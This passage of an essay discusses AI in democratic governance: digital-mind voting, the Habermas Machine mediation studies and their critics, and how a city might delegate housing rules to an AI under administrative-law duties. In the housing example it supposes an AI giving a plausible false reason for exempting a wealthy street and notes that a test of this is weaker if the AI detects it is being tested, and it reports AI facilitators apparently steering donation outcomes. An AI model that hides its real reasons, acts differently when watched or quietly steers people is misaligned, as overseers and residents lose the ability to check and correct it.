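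Anyone who then ran just over 20 million copies of a single new mind would outvote everyone else. If every digital mind had a full vote, about half as many copies would be enough. And if the town had no digital minds yet, 10,001 copies made the night before an election would outvote its residents. On Kolodny's view, whoever controlled the copying would become everyone's superior. The copies would also add little accuracy, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

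The town could give each original and its copies a single shared vote, but copies that had lived apart for ten years might be as different as siblings. It could reserve a fixed share of seats for digital minds, but that would mean giving up equal votes. Or it could limit copying, which might seriously restrict beings that reproduce that way.

Whether AI governance would be a downgrade depends on who counts as part of society. If digital minds have interests and humans ignore them, a town governed only by humans could have terrible results even if it treats its human residents well. If digital minds can also be social inferiors, then on Kolodny's argument humans are the upper caste. Estlund would need a justification that reasonable digital minds could accept too. Decisions could pass Danaher's test for digital residents but fail it for humans, because digital residents might easily understand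 decisions that no human could.

The town could protect digital minds from cruelty now and give them votes later. If giving them votes proved a mistake, it could hardly take the votes back from a digital majority without that majority's agreement. This is a reason to wait, but men also told women to wait for generations, so the town would need to say in advance what evidence would end the delay.

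## Using AI to support human deliberation instead of replacing it

In the invented figures for the town, the council that used AI as an aid finished the year with fewer errors than either today's council or the residents' AIs. People who favour that arrangement think society doesn't have to choose between human and AI government. They want AI to help residents understand the problem and one another, while the residents keep the decision. If this works, it avoids most of the objections to AI rule, because people keep the power to correct mistakes and don't answer to a new superior. But an AI that helps people deliberate may also influence what they decide, and if they find its advice quick and useful, it may end up deciding for them.

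### How an AI mediator works

The best-known system of this kind is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., *Science*, 2024) describes the system. The participants never talk to each other, and the system works like a mediator who sees each side separately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept.

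About five people each get five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule treats these predictions as votes and picks the winning drafts. The participants then rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

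The voting rule compares drafts in pairs. Suppose five residents of the town write about the pool and the flood wall, and the machine predicts these rankings.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Close the pool for good | Close it for two years | Keep it open |
| 2 | Keep it open | Close it for two years | Close the pool for good |
| 1 | Close it for two years | Close the pool for good | Keep it open |

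Only one resident likes the two-year closure best, but it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins. If the machine wrongly predicted that one of the pool's two supporters wanted it gone, permanent closure would win instead. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that such mistakes may be more common with people who write in non-standard English, and suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. The real vote also offers some protection, but only if people see the draft they would have preferred.

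### What the Habermas Machine achieved

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group liked, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine took seconds to write a statement, compared with several minutes for the human mediators.

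Participants' own views moved closer together. The gap between the percentage of a group in the majority on an issue and the percentage in the minority grew by about eight points, roughly what would happen if one person in every five groups switched to the majority. There was no such change in a separate experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from anything special about AI.

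The machine's statements included minority opinions as well as majority ones. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. But the assembly had no expert witnesses and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that started misinformed could have agreed on something false.

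The researchers think the machine's main advantage is that it could work with far more people than a human mediator can. In their later paper, they imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge these in groups of ten to produce ten statements, and then merge those into one. Anyone could check any of the 111 statements against the ten texts behind it, which is much easier than checking one statement against 1,000 opinions.

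But repeated merging can distort the result. If every stage followed its majority, six residents at each of six tables in each of six clusters could decide the outcome, though they are only 216 of the 1,000 people. A mediator that looks for compromise should do better, but nobody has yet shown that it does with groups that large.

### Later trials and criticisms

An AI can also join a live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to hold five-minute discussions about how to split real donations among charities, $7,200 in all. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room to improve. Participants still preferred having a facilitator.

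Many participants said the facilitator made sure everyone was heard, but participation stayed almost as uneven, and people sent slightly fewer messages. The facilitators also affected where the money went. One type reduced the share for a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues noticed that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which may have made those proposals seem more reasonable. They had not planned to look for this steering, so it needs further testing. If it is real, a town could not rely on residents to notice it, because they would probably be pleased with the meeting.

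In *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, the British think tank Demos reports on a trial closer to real politics, which it ran in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed social care, and 41 of them then discussed the subject over three online sessions. For part of the time, software, rather than a human facilitator, prompted quiet participants. Between 83% and 93% felt they had opportunities to share their ideas, but there were long silences, and one participant said two others had hardly spoken. Demos concluded that it was too early to do without human facilitators.

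AI mediation may also put some people off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if it was run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. The study didn't show them what an AI mediator produces, so experience might change their minds. If not, a system meant to widen participation could lose the people who most distrust AI.

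If organisers simulated the residents to avoid the problem of attendance, the simulated meeting would probably make the town look more united about the flood wall than it is. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In the fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups had, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right.

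Other critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement, keeps participants apart, and reduces them to writing and rating opinions. Participants did not choose the questions, which a language model proposed and the researchers screened. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas himself did not want people to organise deliberation around consensus.

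Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of what people disagree about, and that such systems should produce proposals for people to discuss, not binding policies. This answers the complaint about forced agreement but not the one about isolation. Isolation matters if, as DeliberationBench suggested, talking to fellow citizens reduces party divisions more than talking to an AI does.

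### What losers need from a democratic decision

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali object that these systems can bypass the most important part of democracy. They argue that democracy lets people with conflicting interests live together, partly by giving the losers a reason to accept defeat. A resident who loses a show of hands on the pool can count the votes herself. If a language model announces what the town has agreed on, she can't retrace how it reached that conclusion or be sure that nobody tampered with it.

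The critics also doubt that politics is short of proposals. They argue that disputes usually persist because people's interests conflict, and that a new statement may attract support only because it is vague. Almost any method looks good when participants have little at stake, as they did in the experiments. The critics object even more strongly to AI agents that represent absent voters, because such agents treat people's views as fixed. Residents who send an agent never have to face their opponents, so they have little chance to change their minds.

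This objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. Anyone can inspect its voting rule, and real people cast the final votes, but nobody can fully inspect the models that write the drafts and predict the rankings. The objection is therefore stronger when a council treats the winning statement as a public mandate than when residents use it as a first draft to argue over.

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions but welcome them in the "informal public sphere", where people get information, talk to each other and hold leaders to account. There, AI could moderate online discussions, reorder social media feeds, translate and simplify official documents, and counter conspiracy theories. They also accept some online forums that use AI to show people what other citizens think, provided the forums aren't presented as settling anything.

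They also accept AI summaries of public consultations in principle, once tests show that the summaries preserve rare but important points. They would hold an AI to a higher standard than a civil servant, because officials' different biases partly cancel out, while one widely used model would repeat the same bias in every consultation.

Limiting AI to informal uses may offer less protection than it seems to. An AI that orders the town's news feed doesn't set the budget, but it can affect which complaints reach the council.

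### What is working and what is missing

Weinberg's account of AI-assisted deliberation for the Carnegie Endowment is more hopeful. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question, which a city government could hardly have done before. California used similar tools to gather views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. AI can also translate between participants, provide captions, explain technical documents, and track what became of each recommendation. These uses help governments hear from more people, but the examples don't show that the resulting decisions were better.

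Weinberg thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist but governments lack the staff and rules to use them well. Few public bodies can audit what they buy, and private vendors control most of the software. AI for deliberation has no established standard, unlike election technology, which has international monitoring norms. Weinberg would disqualify any tool that protects minority views less well than human summarisers do, and would let participants check a summary before it goes to the people in charge.

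In one of his examples, a city receives 10,000 comments on a transport plan, and 200 of them are about harm to one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might reduce those 200 to a vague line about "community impact". An official could catch this by reading 300 comments chosen at random. About six would be expected to mention the harm, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. The official could then ask why the summary left the neighbourhood out. This check would take a few days of work, so the number of comments wouldn't justify skipping it.

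### Rules for delegating to experts

If a government wants an AI to do more than summarise, it has to oversee a system that knows more than the people in charge. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that administrative law already deals with this problem. The US Congress gives power to agencies that know more than legislators or judges about subjects such as drug safety, and that may pursue their own aims. Caputo is writing about using AI to help regulate AI, but the rules he borrows from administrative law could apply to other areas of government.

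Under these rules, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit when delegating major questions. Agencies must announce proposed rules, consider the public's comments, and give their true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Courts can examine whether agencies considered the evidence. Caputo thinks some decisions, such as those on the military use of autonomous AI, may need to stay with humans or under close human instruction.

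A judge can enforce these duties without being an expert. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the US Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags because the agency had not properly considered the obvious option of requiring airbags alone. The judges could see this without knowing which device was best.

### An AI that sets a city's housing rules

Suppose a city wants an AI to write its rules on building heights, parking and the number of homes on each plot. The council could tell it to make room for 2,000 new homes a year, keep them out of the flood zone, and ensure that no existing home loses more than an hour of winter sunlight. These limits contain the main moral choices, so the council should debate and vote on them. A vaguer instruction, such as "make housing fair", would leave the AI to decide what fairness means. The council should also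 reserve some decisions for itself, such as whether to demolish occupied homes or end limits on rent.

The AI then proposes raising the height limit near the station from three storeys to six. Residents have 60 days to comment. One writes that the sewers in Mill Street already overflow after heavy rain, which isn't in the city's data. The AI must reply in writing and either change the proposal or explain why the sewers have enough capacity. An official whose name is on the decision then accepts or rejects the proposal.

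The duty to give reasons needs some adapting, because an AI can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. Suppose it exempts Orchard Street, where the richest residents live, and gives as its reason that the road is too narrow for construction traffic. As with the town's budget, the city could run the AI again with one fact changed, this time making the road wider. If the AI still exempts the street, the road's width was not the whole reason. The test is less reliable if the AI detects that it is being tested.

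Finally, a resident of Mill Street could ask a court to review the rule. The judge would check whether the AI had followed the council's limits, considered the evidence about the sewers and answered the main objections. If it hadn't, the rule would go back for revision. Danaher thinks residents need the power to challenge decisions, and this review would give them much of that power.

Too many rules could overwhelm the system. A planning department might issue 20 rules a year, but an AI could write a separate one for each of 40,000 plots. If residents challenged only 1% of them and each case took a week, one judge working 50 weeks a year would need eight years to hear them all. An AI judge could work faster, but might make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the rules. Residents could also use AI to send in more comments than officials could read. The city could limit the AI to a few general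 rules, but would lose some of the benefit of fitting rules to each plot.

The comparison with agencies has other limits. An official who sees colleagues breaking the law can refuse to help or tell a journalist, but people can't count on copies of an AI to do the same. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and notes that American administrative law is in upheaval. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that judges had been giving agencies too much freedom to interpret the laws that empower them. If courts still disagree about how far to trust human experts, copying the rules for agencies won't settle how far to trust AI, but it would give the city a list of duties to enforce from the first day.

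### Whether an adviser stays an adviser

Even a well-designed arrangement in which AI advises and councillors decide may not last, because the AI could become the real decision-maker without the council ever voting for that. Suppose the councillors have 400 hours a year to study AI drafts. With 50 drafts, they can spend eight hours on each. If the AI produces 800, they have only half an hour for each, even though they work as hard as before and the law still requires their approval. Officials who no longer write drafts also lose the skill to judge them.

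The research on AI deliberation has moved in the same direction. Michiel Bakker helped build the Habermas Machine, in which people write their own opinions and vote on the group statements an AI drafts from them. By 2026 he had also worked on Habermolt, where agents write opinions and vote on behalf of absent users. Low and Duys explain that AI mediators only modestly widen participation, because people still have to find the time. Agents remove that limit, but few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents.

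Low and colleagues point out that the problem of correcting an agent also gets worse as the agent becomes more useful. When a Habermolt user fixes a mistake in an agent's memory, the agent's future opinions change but its old ones don't. The user has to find and correct each of those by hand, which takes more work the more the agent has been used.

Competition between cities adds to the pressure to hand decisions to AI. If a neighbouring city lets its AI approve housing in a week, builders may not wait six months for a city that requires public comment. Bentham's Bulldog would welcome some of this shift once AI judgement is clearly better than people's. But speed and convenience would push a council to rely on a mediocre AI too.

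There are reasons to think AI can keep supporting human deliberation without replacing it. Opinion polls are much cheaper and quicker than elections, and often predict them well, but democracies haven't replaced elections with polls. Some courts still use juries, although a judge alone would be faster. In both cases, the law leaves the decision to voters or jurors, and some people have a strong interest in keeping it there, such as a party that expects to win the next election.

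Human review of an AI's drafts is harder to protect than elections are, because a councillor can skim drafts in private, dozens of times a year, and usually nothing goes wrong. Elections are rare and public, so people notice when somebody skips one.

A city could make the human step more like an election by limiting how many AI proposals the council considers, so that each gets a fixed amount of time. It could also have councillors record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, and let every AI-written rule expire after five years unless the council debates it again. These measures work by slowing the city's decisions, so the council will have to defend the delay to people waiting for housing.
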